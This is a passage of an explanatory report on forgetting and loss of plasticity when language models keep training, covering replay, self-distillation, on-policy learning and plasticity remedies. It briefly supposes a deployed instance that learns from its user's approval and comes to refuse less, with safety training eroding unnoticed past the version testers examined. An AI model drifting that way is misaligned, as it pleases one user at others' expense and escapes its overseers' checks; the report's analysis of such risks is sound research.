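| None | 2.44 | 2.50 | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.26 | 2.50 | 2.83 | 1.12 |
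| 5% | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.21 | 2.51 | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 25% | not tested | not tested | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.16 | 2.54 | 2.24 | 1.22 |
| Retraining from scratch on both | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.26 | 1.25 |

Without replay, training on German reduced the probability that the model typically gave to the next token of old English text from about 11% to 3%. Replaying 1% old text prevented half of the rise in English loss. Replaying 25% prevented almost nine tenths of it and raised the German loss only from 1.11 to 1.16. At 50%, the updated model was slightly better in both languages than a model retrained from scratch on all the data, and the update took 200 billion tokens compared with 500 billion for retraining.

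A larger model, with nearly 10 billion weights, gave a similar result on the newer English text. Its loss on the old text rose by 0.23 without replay and by 0.04 with 5% replay. Its loss averaged 1.89 over old and new text, against 1.87 for retraining. In these experiments, limiting forgetting with replay took about a twentieth of the training budget when the new text resembled the old, and perhaps a quarter when it was in another language.

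DeepSeek has used the same approach on a much larger scale. Ibrahim and colleagues report that the company continued pretraining its V2 model on 6 trillion tokens, with 30% replay. The model became much better at writing code and kept most of its ability in ordinary language.

These were planned updates on broad collections of text. When Ibrahim and colleagues instead trained a model on one domain at a time, the results were poor, and they advise developers to mix domains wherever possible. An instance whose work changes from month to month receives its data one domain at a time. Most of their experiments also involved a single update, so they provide little evidence about the effects of a hundred updates.

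### Replay that the model writes itself

The original training data is often enormous or secret, which would seem to rule out replay for anyone but the developer. But a language model has learned to produce text like the text it was trained on, so it can write a substitute. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, tested how well this works. Their procedure has three steps:

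1. Make a frozen copy of the model before the new training starts.
2. Have the copy write passages from scratch, choosing each token at random according to its own probabilities.
3. Train the working model on the new data, with a penalty for any change in its predictions on the copy's passages.

The loss becomes

total loss = loss on new data + λ × KL(old ‖ new)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

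KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q)

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. If the copy gives two words a 50% chance each and the working model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.51. It is zero when the two models agree. The order matters, since swapping p and q in this example gives 0.37.

A simpler version drops the KL term and trains on the copy's passages by ordinary next-word prediction. On average this moves the weights in the same direction, because the passages are sampled from the copy's probabilities. But each position in a passage shows only the one word the copy sampled, so the signal is noisier than a comparison of all the probabilities.

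Marek and colleagues first tried the method on a tiny model that learned addition, digit reversal, digit sorting and modular addition in turn. With standard training, the model forgot the earlier tasks each time it learned a new one. With self-generated replay, it retained all four, even though the researchers had stored no examples. They then trained a larger model, with 205 million weights, on general text followed by mathematical text. The KL penalty reduced forgetting the most, and passages written by the model limited forgetting about as well as the real data did.

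Chat models have learned to answer questions and may not be able to write realistic ones themselves, so the researchers gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that opens a document. It produced the kind of text found in pretraining data, including the start of a medical paper, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. The researchers then taught the model Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, from about 200,000 examples. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge, but the KL penalty prevented almost all of that loss.

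Public text from another developer's training set worked equally well when used with the KL penalty. But ordinary next-word training on it caused more forgetting than no replay at all, probably because the model had to learn a second new dataset as well as Verilog.

Self-generated replay has two weaknesses for a model that is updated over months. The chat model's passages resembled web documents, not conversations in which an assistant declines a request, and the three tests did not cover refusals, so the method might protect knowledge while the model's safety training weakens. Mistakes could also build up, because each new copy starts from the latest version of the model and cannot write about anything that version has lost. Training on four arithmetic tasks in a row caused no visible harm, but a deployed model might go through hundreds of updates.

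Replay adds a moderate amount of computation, since the replay batches were by default a quarter of the size of the new-data batches. It can also save time, because it let the researchers use a high learning rate without the usual forgetting. A low rate reduces forgetting too, but halving the rate roughly doubles the number of steps needed to learn the new task. The researchers cite a 2026 result by Suhas Kotha and Percy Liang, who found that replaying pretraining data can help a model learn a new task from fewer examples. If that holds widely, it would offset part of the extra computation.

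### When the weights are full

Replay cannot make room for new information in a model that is already full. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models store 2 to 4 bits of information per weight. At that rate, a model with 6 million weights could hold 1.5 to 3 megabytes, about as much as a few books of plain text.

The researchers trained one model of this size on about 20 tokens per weight, a normal amount, and another on 17,000 tokens per weight. They then taught both models Spanish, using the KL penalty to protect their English. The first model improved in Spanish without getting worse in English. With a weak penalty, the second model reached the target in Spanish but lost a great deal of English. With a strong penalty, it kept its English but never reached the target.

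While a model has spare capacity, some weight settings fit both the old and the new data, and replay steers training towards them. Once the model is full, no such setting exists, and each new pattern has to displace an old one. When the researchers trained models of different sizes to the same pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less afterwards, which fits this explanation. Replay reduced forgetting more than size did.

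This ceiling is real, but it limits how much information a model stores, which is different from its capability. A full model could still learn a dangerous skill by overwriting thousands of rarely used facts, and its developer could also build a larger model. Nobody outside the companies can tell how close the leading models are to full. Small models designed to run cheaply are the most likely to be near the limit, since developers train some of them on up to 60,000 tokens per weight.

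The evidence for the limit itself comes from models far smaller than any in commercial use. Most of the experiments used models with at most 46 million weights, and only the Verilog experiment used one with more than a billion. The researchers also inferred spare capacity from model size and pretraining loss rather than measuring stored information directly.

### Why on-policy training forgets less

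Some training methods cause little forgetting even without replay. In on-policy training, which reinforcement learning usually uses, a model learns from answers it has just produced, whereas in supervised fine-tuning it imitates answers that someone else wrote.

Suppose a question has four possible answers, and both A and B are right. The model gives A a probability of 40% and B 10%, and the two wrong answers share the remaining 50%. Reinforcement learning rewards A and B whenever the model produces them, which at best doubles their probabilities to 80% and 20%. Training on answers from a human expert who always writes B pushes the model towards 100% for B. Either way the model ends up always right, but its KL divergence from the original, KL(new ‖ old), is 0.69 after reinforcement learning and 2.30 after imitation. Imitating the expert therefore changes the model much more than the task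 requires.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove that under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward always finds the fully correct solution closest to the starting model. Real neural networks do not meet all of these assumptions, so the proof helps explain why reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the starting model but does not guarantee that it will.

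Their experiments support this tendency. They trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and a 7-billion-weight robot model on picking up a can. For each task they trained dozens of versions with different settings, some by imitation and some by reinforcement learning, and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. Reinforcement learning improved the language models on the new task while their scores on six unrelated tests hardly changed, whereas imitation lowered those scores as the new skill improved. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from imitation came with large losses on the other tests.

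To find out what governs forgetting, the researchers used a network small enough to train hundreds of times. They first trained it to recognise clothes and to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. They then trained it on the digits alone and measured how much of its ability to recognise clothes it lost. The digit task had many perfect solutions, because any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit.

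Across all the methods, forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against the KL divergence between the original and new models on the digit task. The curve accounted for 96% of the variation. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58%, which agrees with the comparison of Qwen2.5-Coder and OpenThinker in the previous section. For the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation, which is still a strong relationship but would leave a wide margin of error in predicting how much a particular update will make a model forget.

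The researchers tested directly whether a small change in outputs protects old skills, since a correlation alone would not show this. They calculated the set of correct digit labels that would change the network's outputs least and trained a copy to imitate them. This copy forgot even less than the copies trained by reinforcement learning. Imitating the outputs of a network that had already gone through reinforcement learning did as well as reinforcement learning itself. A test on chemistry questions ruled out learning from wrong answers as the explanation. A method that learned only from the model's own correct answers preserved old skills about as well as full reinforcement learning, while a method that used other models' wrong answers caused as much forgetting as ordinary imitation.

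Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights. Reinforcement learning caused no noticeable average drop in performance on the untrained tasks, which included two sets of safety questions. Removing the KL penalty that many developers add to reinforcement learning made little difference in all but one of the settings tested, which suggests that on-policy data was the main reason forgetting was limited. The data has to be fairly fresh, because imitating correct answers that the model had written before training began still caused considerable forgetting. Writing a new set of answers for each pass through the data reduced forgetting substantially.

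Chen and colleagues also explain why this result surprised people. Imitation minimises KL(target ‖ model), which penalises the model for missing any part of the target. Reinforcement learning minimises KL(model ‖ target), which allows the model to fit one part of the target and abandon the rest, so one might expect it to cause more forgetting. It did in a simulation with a single bell curve, because the curve had to move away from the old material to cover the new. With two bell curves, reinforcement learning moved one to the new material and left the other in place, while imitation shifted probability away from the old material. A language model already has many kinds of behaviour, so the second simulation is probably the better guide.

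Nobody has yet explained how a change in outputs on a new task damages skills that the task doesn't use. These groups also haven't tested the relationship on the largest models. When Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal repeated the chemistry experiment using only imitation on models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights, the trade-off was the same at every size. This qualifies Harmon and colleagues' finding that larger models lose a smaller share of what they know.

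On-policy training is also limited because it can only reward answers the model produces. If the model gives the right answer once in a million attempts, training will hardly ever have a correct answer to reward. This slows the learning of very unfamiliar skills but doesn't cap it, because each rewarded success makes the next one more likely.

### Learning from examples by self-distillation

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, and many useful tasks can't be checked automatically. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found a way to train on-policy from worked examples instead. A single model serves as both teacher and student. The student is given only a question and writes an answer. The teacher is given the same question and an expert's solution, and calculates its own next-token probabilities at each point in the student's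 answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The model gradually learns to do without an example what it could already do with one in its context window.

The method depends on a teacher that is better than the student but similar to it. On a test of software tools, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 42% of the questions correctly by itself and 100% when given a solution. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by ordinary imitation.

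The researchers then trained one model on chemistry questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn. With ordinary imitation, the model began to lose each skill as soon as training moved to the next. With self-distillation, it kept the earlier skills as it learned the later ones, and its performance on unrelated tests held up. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the premise about damage, although the sequence included only three skills.

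Self-distillation also taught the model new facts. The researchers collected about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles that the model had never seen, all about natural disasters in 2025. After self-distillation, the model gave fully correct answers to 89% of questions about them, compared with 80% after imitating written answers and 9% after continued pretraining on the articles alone. On questions that relied on the new facts without mentioning them, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, it scored 98%, compared with 80% and 7% for the other two methods.

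These gains took about two and a half times as much computation as imitation and four times as long. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues also report that some forgetting remained, and that the method struggled to turn a model that answers immediately into one that reasons step by step. The method also needs a model that learns well from examples in context. On the chemistry questions, it did worse than imitation at 3 billion weights, but better by four points at 7 billion and by seven at 14 billion. If the trend continues, this requirement will become less of a barrier to accumulating skills as models improve.

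On-policy self-distillation can harm models that already reason at length. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) applied it to five such models, using mathematics problems with full solutions. All five got worse at competition mathematics. The smallest model's score fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, a relative drop of 17%, while the least affected model lost less than one point.

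A teacher that has seen the solution doesn't need to reconsider, so it gives low probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe", which reasoning models use when they do. The student learns to write these words less often, and its reasoning becomes shorter and more confident even though it has no solution to copy. The evidence supports this explanation. The smallest model's score rose to 39.2% when it learned from a larger teacher that had not seen the solutions, but fell to 35.0% when the same teacher could see them. The one model trained with its reasoning mode switched off was almost unchanged.

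When the researchers limited answers to about 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as before or better. The loss in performance appeared only when the models could use more tokens to reason, so someone who checked an updated model with short answers could conclude that it had improved.

The two results are compatible. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues also trained a reasoning model on medical questions, and its accuracy rose from 31.2% to 43.7% while its answers became about 9% shorter. They measured the skill they were teaching and gave the teacher no worked reasoning. Kaur and colleagues found that giving the teacher only the final answer did less harm than giving it the full solution.

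### What multi-stage training implies

Developers already train each model in several stages, on very different material. Andrew Lampinen argues in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that the finished models would not work if each stage badly damaged the results of earlier ones or used up the ability to learn.

Lampinen attributes this resilience mostly to model size and pretraining, and notes that pretraining helps more as models get larger. In wider networks, the gradients for different tasks are closer to perpendicular, so a step for one task affects the others less. He thinks continual learning research went wrong by focusing on small networks trained on many tasks.

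He concludes that size and pretraining have greatly reduced interference without eliminating it. He thinks the harder problem is now cumulative learning, in which each thing learned makes the next easier to learn. For example, a mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts picks up another one quickly. Language models can often do something similar within one context window, but there is no general method for carrying the benefit into later work.

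The argument shows that damage from later training need not cancel the gains, which refutes the strongest form of the first premise. It is weaker evidence about online updates, because developers choose the data for each stage, test the result, and can go back and try again if the model gets worse. The public sees only the training sequences that worked. The experiments in this section involved similar selection, since the researchers often tried many settings and reported the best. An unattended online update is made only once, on whatever data comes from that day's work. If that data is narrow, the damage can be severe, as with the mathematics model described earlier.

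Software can do some of what people do during training. An operator could have it save the weights before each online update, run a fixed set of tests afterwards, and restore the old version if the scores drop. That would make harmful forgetting less likely and let gains accumulate, so the model could drift further from the version that testers examined. The checks would catch only what the tests measure. Stephanie Chan warned in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, a talk at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, that many techniques for evaluating and aligning AI assume a single unchanging model and are not suited to models that keep learning.

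### Remedies for developers and lone instances

The remedies are not equally available to a developer updating a shared model and to an instance that learns alone from its own user.

| Remedy | What it requires | Developer | Lone instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of original data | Access to the training data | Yes | Only if the developer supplies it |
| Self-generated replay | A frozen copy and extra computation | Yes | Yes |
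| Reinforcement learning | A way to score answers | Yes | Mainly where an automatic check exists |
| Self-distillation | Good examples and a capable model | Yes | Possibly, from a user's corrections |
| A larger model | New weights and a great deal of training | Yes | No |
| Testing and discarding updates | Saved versions and suitable tests | Yes | Only if someone has automated it |

Self-generated replay narrows the gap most, because it needs neither stored data nor outside help. An instance could also measure the KL divergence between its current and original versions on its recent work, and stop any update that changes its outputs too much. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal point out that this measurement requires no old data.

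A reliable signal of what to learn is the hardest thing for a lone instance to obtain. Programming provides one when code can be tested, but much office work does not. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues used expert demonstrations and left learning from ordinary user conversations or poor demonstrations to future research. An instance could instead use its user's approval as the reward. On-policy training would then help it keep its general abilities while it learned whatever pleased that user. In Barez's example of the coding assistant, that includes refusing less often.

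## Loss of plasticity: what it is and what causes it

The argument's second premise is that long training reduces a network's ability to learn, an effect researchers call loss of plasticity. They have shown it many times in small networks that learn hundreds or thousands of tasks in a row. They disagree about its cause, but several simple changes to training can prevent most of it.

### What counts as a loss

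A network has lost plasticity when its earlier training has made it worse at learning new material. Forgetting is a loss of performance on old tasks, and either problem can occur without the other. For example, a network can master every new task but forget the previous one, or it can keep all its skills but be unable to learn another.

Slow progress can have causes other than loss of plasticity. A model that already answers 95% of the questions in a field can gain only five more percentage points, however well it learns. The learning rate may also be too low, as it was for the models that learned German poorly in the continued pretraining experiments. Loss of plasticity is the better explanation when a network learns a new task less well than a fresh network does, whatever learning rate the researchers try. For a pretrained language model, an earlier copy of the same model is a fairer comparison,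 because a fresh network knows no language.

Loss of plasticity is also different from running out of capacity, the limit that Marek and colleagues studied. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* that a network with a billion weights may be able to represent a solution that training can no longer reach.

### Failing to fit and failing to generalise

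Plasticity loss takes two forms. The network can no longer fit new training data, or it fits the data well but does worse on examples it hasn't seen.

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, gave a clear example of poorer generalisation. They trained an 18-layer classifier on half of an image dataset until it had learned those images, then continued training it on the whole dataset. They trained a second network on the whole dataset from random weights. Both networks fitted the training images, but on new images from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the continued network scored 74.4% and the fresh one 78.0%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, they scored 35.0% and 41.4%. On SVHN, an easier set of house numbers, their scores were almost the same.

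The researchers had split the images at random, so both halves contained the same kinds of images. Even a few passes through the first half did harm. Some combinations of learning rate and batch size closed the gap, but training then took about as long as starting again. Those networks' final weights bore little relation to their starting values, which suggests that the networks had discarded most of what they had learned in the first round.

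The two forms may have different causes. *The Dual Nature of Plasticity Loss in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) links failure to train with a collapse of the network's internal representations, and poor generalisation with increasingly chaotic behaviour. An operator would find poor generalisation harder to notice, because the model would still do well on the work it had just trained on.

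### Two ways to measure it

One way to measure loss of plasticity is to train a network on a long sequence of equally hard tasks and compare its results on later tasks with those on earlier ones. Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023), in *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, recommend using the error at the end of each task. Error always jumps when the task changes, so an average over the whole task can suggest a loss of plasticity even when the final error is just as low on later tasks.

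The other measurement uses a separate probe task. Lyle and colleagues define plasticity as

P(θ) = b − average final loss on the probe tasks

Here θ is the network's weights when plasticity is measured, and b is the loss of a baseline that has learned nothing. The researchers copy the network, train the copy on a probe task for a fixed number of steps (2,000 in their experiments), record its loss and discard the copy. They do the same with the network as it was before training began. If b is 1 and the loss is 0.1 for the copy of the original network and 0.4 for the later copy, plasticity has fallen from 0.9 to 0.6.

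An operator could run such a probe on a deployed model without changing it, but the result depends on the choice of probe. Lyle and colleagues used practically arbitrary targets, so that nothing a network already knew would help it. This separates the benefit of prior knowledge from the ability to learn, but a deployed language model mostly learns things related to what it knows. It could do badly on such a probe and still learn a new programming library quickly.

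### The classic demonstration

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, presents the best-known evidence. Each task was to tell apart two classes, such as cats and houses, from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. For each task, a network made 250 passes through 1,200 small training images and then classified 200 new ones. Half a million pairs were available, and later pairs were no harder than earlier ones.

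The network classified up to 88% of the test images correctly on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, its accuracy had fallen close to that of a linear network, which only adds up weighted pixel values, or below it. This happened at every learning rate tested. An earlier report of the work, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, 2023), gives a fall from 89% to 77%. Guessing would score 50%, so the network still learned a good deal from each task.

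In another experiment, the researchers taught an 18-layer network to recognise five classes from CIFAR-100 and then added five more at a time. They kept the old classes in the training data so that forgetting would not affect the result. Until it had 40 classes, the network did better than one retrained from scratch on the same images. After that it fell behind, and with all 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower.

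A third test used handwritten digits. For each of 800 tasks, the researchers scrambled the pixels of all 60,000 images in a new way and showed them to the network once. Accuracy rose over the first tasks and then declined steadily. They also compared networks with 100 to 10,000 units per layer over 150 tasks. All of them lost plasticity, and the smallest lost the most.

Dohare and colleagues conclude that standard deep learning does not work when learning has to continue. They say that loss of plasticity builds up gradually and may not appear over a small number of tasks. A model that took on one new task a day would need five and a half years to reach its 2,000th. But the digit experiment showed a decline much sooner, so we can't predict from the number of tasks alone how long a network will stay able to learn.

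### Why later learning slows down

A new network starts with small random weights, but it starts the 2,000th task with the weights it had at the end of the previous one. The original weights must have had some useful property that these later weights lack.

Networks may lose plasticity partly because some units stop responding. Many networks use ReLU units, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero if it is negative. If the sum is negative for every example, small changes to the unit's incoming weights don't affect the loss. The gradient for those weights is zero, so training doesn't change them, and the unit is called dead. In the digit experiment, up to a quarter of the units died over 800 tasks.

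The training method can make this worse. Most developers use Adam, a version of gradient descent that divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. By default, the average of the squares adjusts much more slowly. Suppose the gradients have all been 0.01 and a new task raises them to 1. Ten steps later, the first average has reached 0.65, but the square root of the second is only 0.10, so each step is about 6.5 times its normal size. Lyle and colleagues showed that such jumps can kill most of a network's units. If both averages adjust at the same speed, the ratio cannot rise above 1. Dohare and colleagues used this setting and got much smaller jumps, but their networks still lost plasticity.

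Growing weights may also cause loss of plasticity. Large weights tend to make the loss curve much more sharply in some directions than in others, and the direction with the sharpest curve limits the learning rate, because a step that is too long overshoots. In the earlier example with two weights, the old loss has a curvature of 10 along x and 0.1 along y. A learning rate of 0.1 removes all the error in x in one step but only 1% of the error in y, so removing 90% of the error in y takes about 230 steps.

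A network's representations can also lose dimensions. Each layer represents an input as a list of numbers, one per unit, which the next layer uses. If many units respond in almost the same way, the list contains less information than its length suggests. Researchers measure this with the effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the representations vary. Four directions of equal strength have an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97% of the strength and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2. A network that represents every image in nearly the same way has little information to use when learning a new task.

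The most recent proposal concerns the curvature of the new task's loss. Prakash, He and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, analysed a simplified network in which training reduces the error in each direction separately. After K steps, the share of the error that remains in a direction is

(1 − ηλ)^K

where η is the learning rate and λ is the curvature in that direction. With a learning rate of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, a direction with curvature 1 keeps less than 0.01% of its error, but a direction with curvature 0.01 keeps 90%. If most of the new task's error lies in flat directions, the network can't learn the task in the time available.

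Spectral collapse happens when the loss surface loses its curvature in most directions. On pairs of ImageNet classes, Prakash and colleagues found many directions with usable curvature at the start of the 50th task and only a few by the 300th. The collapse came before the networks failed to learn, and networks with more of these directions reached higher accuracy.

Flat directions in the old task's loss help limit forgetting, but the network learns very little by moving along flat directions in the new task's loss.

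### Why researchers disagree about the cause

Lewandowski and colleagues tested several of the older explanations on 1,280 images of digits whose labels they repeatedly shuffled, changing only the function that each unit applies to its inputs. Networks with ReLU units lost plasticity, and so did networks with leaky ReLU units, which pass on a weak signal when their input is negative and so don't die in the same way. Networks with tanh units, which follow a smooth curve, kept their plasticity in this experiment even though their representations lost dimensions. The leaky ReLU network still lost plasticity when the researchers added a penalty that kept the number of dimensions high. Every older explanation they examined, including growing weights and shrinking updates, predicted the wrong result for at least one kind of unit.

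They concluded that the loss of curved directions fits all the cases. Prakash and colleagues go further and treat dead units, growing weights and lost dimensions as aspects of spectral collapse. Their main evidence is an experiment in which a penalty called L2-ER preserved both curvature and plasticity, and both collapsed when they removed it. But the penalty works by keeping weights small and representations varied, so the experiment can't show that curvature matters independently of those two things. They acknowledge that their causal claim rests on experiments rather than proof, and that they have no results for language models.

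Lyle (2024), in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, argues instead that several independent mechanisms cause plasticity loss. Blocking one can leave another active, and combining remedies for different mechanisms brings additional benefits. This could be true even if Prakash and colleagues are right about curvature, because several mechanisms might each flatten the loss.

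Some results don't fit any of these accounts well. Dohare and colleagues found that dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, made plasticity loss worse without any matching change in dead units, weight size or effective rank. A form of normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs, also eventually made plasticity loss worse in their experiments, although Lyle and colleagues had found another form to be among the best remedies. No single cause has general support, so nobody can yet predict from theory how quickly a given model will lose plasticity.

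### Resetting units and restraining weights

Dohare and colleagues also offered a remedy, continual backpropagation, which keeps supplying the network with fresh random units. Each unit has a usefulness score:

new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × |output| × (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights)

A unit scores low if it rarely produces a strong output or if the next layer largely ignores it. Training then repeats these steps:

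1. Take an ordinary gradient step and update every unit's score.
2. Treat a unit as mature once it has gone a set number of steps, such as 1,000, without a reset.
3. In each layer, add a tiny fraction of the number of mature units to a running count.
4. When the count passes 1, reset the mature unit with the lowest score and subtract 1 from the count.

A reset gives the unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so at first it has no effect on the rest of the network. Its score also starts at zero, so without the waiting period the algorithm would soon reset it again. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the last layer had 512 units and the algorithm reset a fraction of one in 100,000 per step, or about one unit in that layer every 200 steps.

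This was enough to remove the loss of plasticity on CIFAR-100. On the ImageNet pairs, the network still performed well after 5,000 tasks. It reached its best accuracy on the last task after about 10 passes through the data, compared with about 125 for a new network, so it was still benefiting from its earlier training.

The score reflects only the data the network is processing now. A unit that supported an old skill gets a low score while the network trains on something else, so the algorithm may reset it. Continual backpropagation therefore does not solve forgetting and could make it worse. Dohare and colleagues partly recognise this when they suggest a score with a longer memory.

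Ash and Adams had proposed a less selective method, called shrink and perturb, which changes every weight:

new weight = λ × old weight + small random noise

Shrink and perturb multiplies every weight by a factor λ and adds a little random noise. With λ at 0.6, a weight of 0.5 becomes roughly 0.3. In simple ReLU networks, shrinking all the weights together makes the network less confident without changing which answer it prefers, and the noise gives dead units a chance to recover. Ash and Adams used the method between rounds of training and closed most of the generalisation gap between networks that continued training and networks trained from scratch. When Dohare and colleagues applied it at every step, it worked almost perfectly on the scrambled digits but only partly on CIFAR-100, and too much noise made matters worse.

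Another approach adds a penalty that pulls weights back while the network learns. L2 regularisation pulls them towards zero. Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy (2023), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization*, pull them towards their initial random values, reasoning that a new network is highly plastic. Their penalty resembles elastic weight consolidation, but it protects the ability to learn rather than performance on an old task. Applied strongly to a pretrained language model, a pull towards the original random weights would presumably erase what the model learned in pretraining. Lewandowski and colleagues use a looser penalty that keeps the overall spread of the weights close to what it was at the start but lets individual weights move further.

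The rankings of these methods are unreliable. Dohare and colleagues found that L2 regularisation preserved plasticity on the ImageNet pairs and that continual backpropagation did so on CIFAR-100. Prakash and colleagues found that each method failed on the problem where it had previously succeeded, while their own L2-ER succeeded on all four problems they tried. Both groups tuned the settings extensively, and each found that its own method worked best. The evidence that some remedy usually works is much stronger. Loss of plasticity is therefore a weakness of standard training that developers can often fix, so it can't be relied on to limit drift permanently.

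### Whether abrupt changes cause the effect

Most of these experiments switch tasks abruptly, often by shuffling every label or pixel. Real change is usually slower. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026) gives the example of the word "sick", which gained the slang meaning "cool" while people still used it to mean "ill".

They tested whether the abruptness of the changes was responsible. In one experiment, a network memorised random labels for images of digits, then had to learn new random labels for the same images. With sudden changes, accuracy fell from 100% to chance within 50 tasks. In the gradual version, they shifted the old labels in steps until every label was equally likely, then shifted them towards the new ones. With 50 small steps between tasks, accuracy stayed almost perfect. With only two steps, accuracy fell, but less than with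 sudden changes. Gradually replacing old examples with new ones also worked on two artificial text tasks, using a very small language model.

Liu and Mou also prove that gradient descent can follow a slowly moving solution without getting stuck. The proof assumes that each new loss is a slightly transformed copy of the last one and that the solution sits in a well-curved basin. Real tasks may not meet these assumptions, but the experiments are still good evidence that much of the severity of plasticity loss in the standard tests comes from sudden changes.

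They don't account for all of it. Dohare and colleagues trained networks on a problem in which only one binary input changed at a time, and error still rose with all six kinds of unit they tried. Those networks had only five hidden units, so the result may not carry over to large ones. They also trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk on a floor whose friction never changed. It improved for about 3 million steps, then got worse, and was failing every attempt after 20 million. In reinforcement learning, a robot's experience changes as its behaviour changes, even if the floor does not. The researchers attribute the decline to forgetting as well as loss of plasticity. Ash and Adams found poorer generalisation even when the task did not change.

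The work of a deployed language model falls somewhere between these extremes. A user may switch from contracts to spreadsheets in an afternoon, but most words keep their meanings, and much of what the model knew about the old work will still help with the new.

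## When language models lose plasticity

Recent experiments show that language models can lose plasticity, but in the models tested so far the loss is small and appears only after very long training. Some released models may already have been trained that long. Most experiments on loss of plasticity used small networks and artificial tasks. Language models might be less prone to it because they are larger and because what they learn from one kind of text usually helps with the next. Long runs of reinforcement learning can stall much sooner, mostly for a different reason.

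### Eight languages in rotation

Earlier studies of language models used made-up text or stopped after a few tasks. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) used real text and a sequence of tasks that could continue indefinitely. They trained models from random weights on 5 billion tokens of English, then on 5 billion each of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, and then began again with a new sample of English. Each cycle used 40 billion tokens, and the longest runs went through 48 cycles.

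The eight models had between 5 million and 314 million weights. These counts leave out the embedding table, which converts each token into a list of numbers and takes up most of a very small model. With the table included, the smallest model had 54 million weights.

After each cycle, the researchers tested how well a copy of the model could learn something new, as Lyle and colleagues had done. They trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was never part of the rotation and belongs to a different language family from the other eight languages. The copy's score was the area under its loss curve during this training. If two copies end at the same loss, the one that gets there sooner has the smaller area, so a lower score means faster learning.

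At first, training on the eight languages made Vietnamese easier to learn. The score improved by 0.5% for the model with 53 million weights and by more than 1.5% for the largest model. Later, models of every size gradually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The researchers had cleared the optimizer's running averages before every task, so stale averages can't explain the decline. Weight size, inactive units and attention patterns didn't track it closely either.

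Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues describe the effect as relatively small. Differences between the languages that came just before the probe often hid it. In a separate comparison, a 5-million-weight model trained only on Russian scored 1.7% worse on Vietnamese than one trained only on English.

They also trained three of the smaller models on all eight languages mixed together, so that the task never changed. All three eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese, so sudden changes of task can't be the whole cause. The model with 27 million weights took 475 billion tokens to become slower than it had been at its first probe, compared with 320 billion when the languages rotated. Mixing the languages may have slowed the decline, but the two figures have different starting points, because the first probe came after 5 billion tokens in the mixed run and after 40 billion in the rotation.

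### A formula for the onset

The researchers then estimated when the decline begins. They ran extra probes after Chinese and German, averaged neighbouring results to reduce noise, and took the task with the lowest score as the onset. A simple formula relates the onset to model size:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

Here P is the number of weights outside the embedding table, and T is the number of tasks, each 5 billion tokens long. Doubling P multiplies T by 2^0.8269, or about 1.77, so larger models lose plasticity later, but T grows slightly more slowly than model size.

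| Weights | Measured onset (tasks) | Tokens by then | Onset from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 30 billion | 4 |
| 12 million | 6 | 30 billion | 9 |
| 27 million | 16 | 80 billion | 19 |
| 39 million | 18 | 90 billion | 25 |
| 53 million | 54 | 270 billion | 32 |
| 83 million | 54 | 270 billion | 46 |
| 106 million | 62 | 310 billion | 56 |
| 314 million | 118 | 590 billion | 138 |

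The claim that larger models gain less than proportionally is plausible but not firmly established. The exponent has a standard error of 0.10 and is less than two standard errors below 1, the value at which onset would grow in proportion to size. A straight line fits the eight points almost as well, although it was much worse at predicting the onset for a model left out of the fit.

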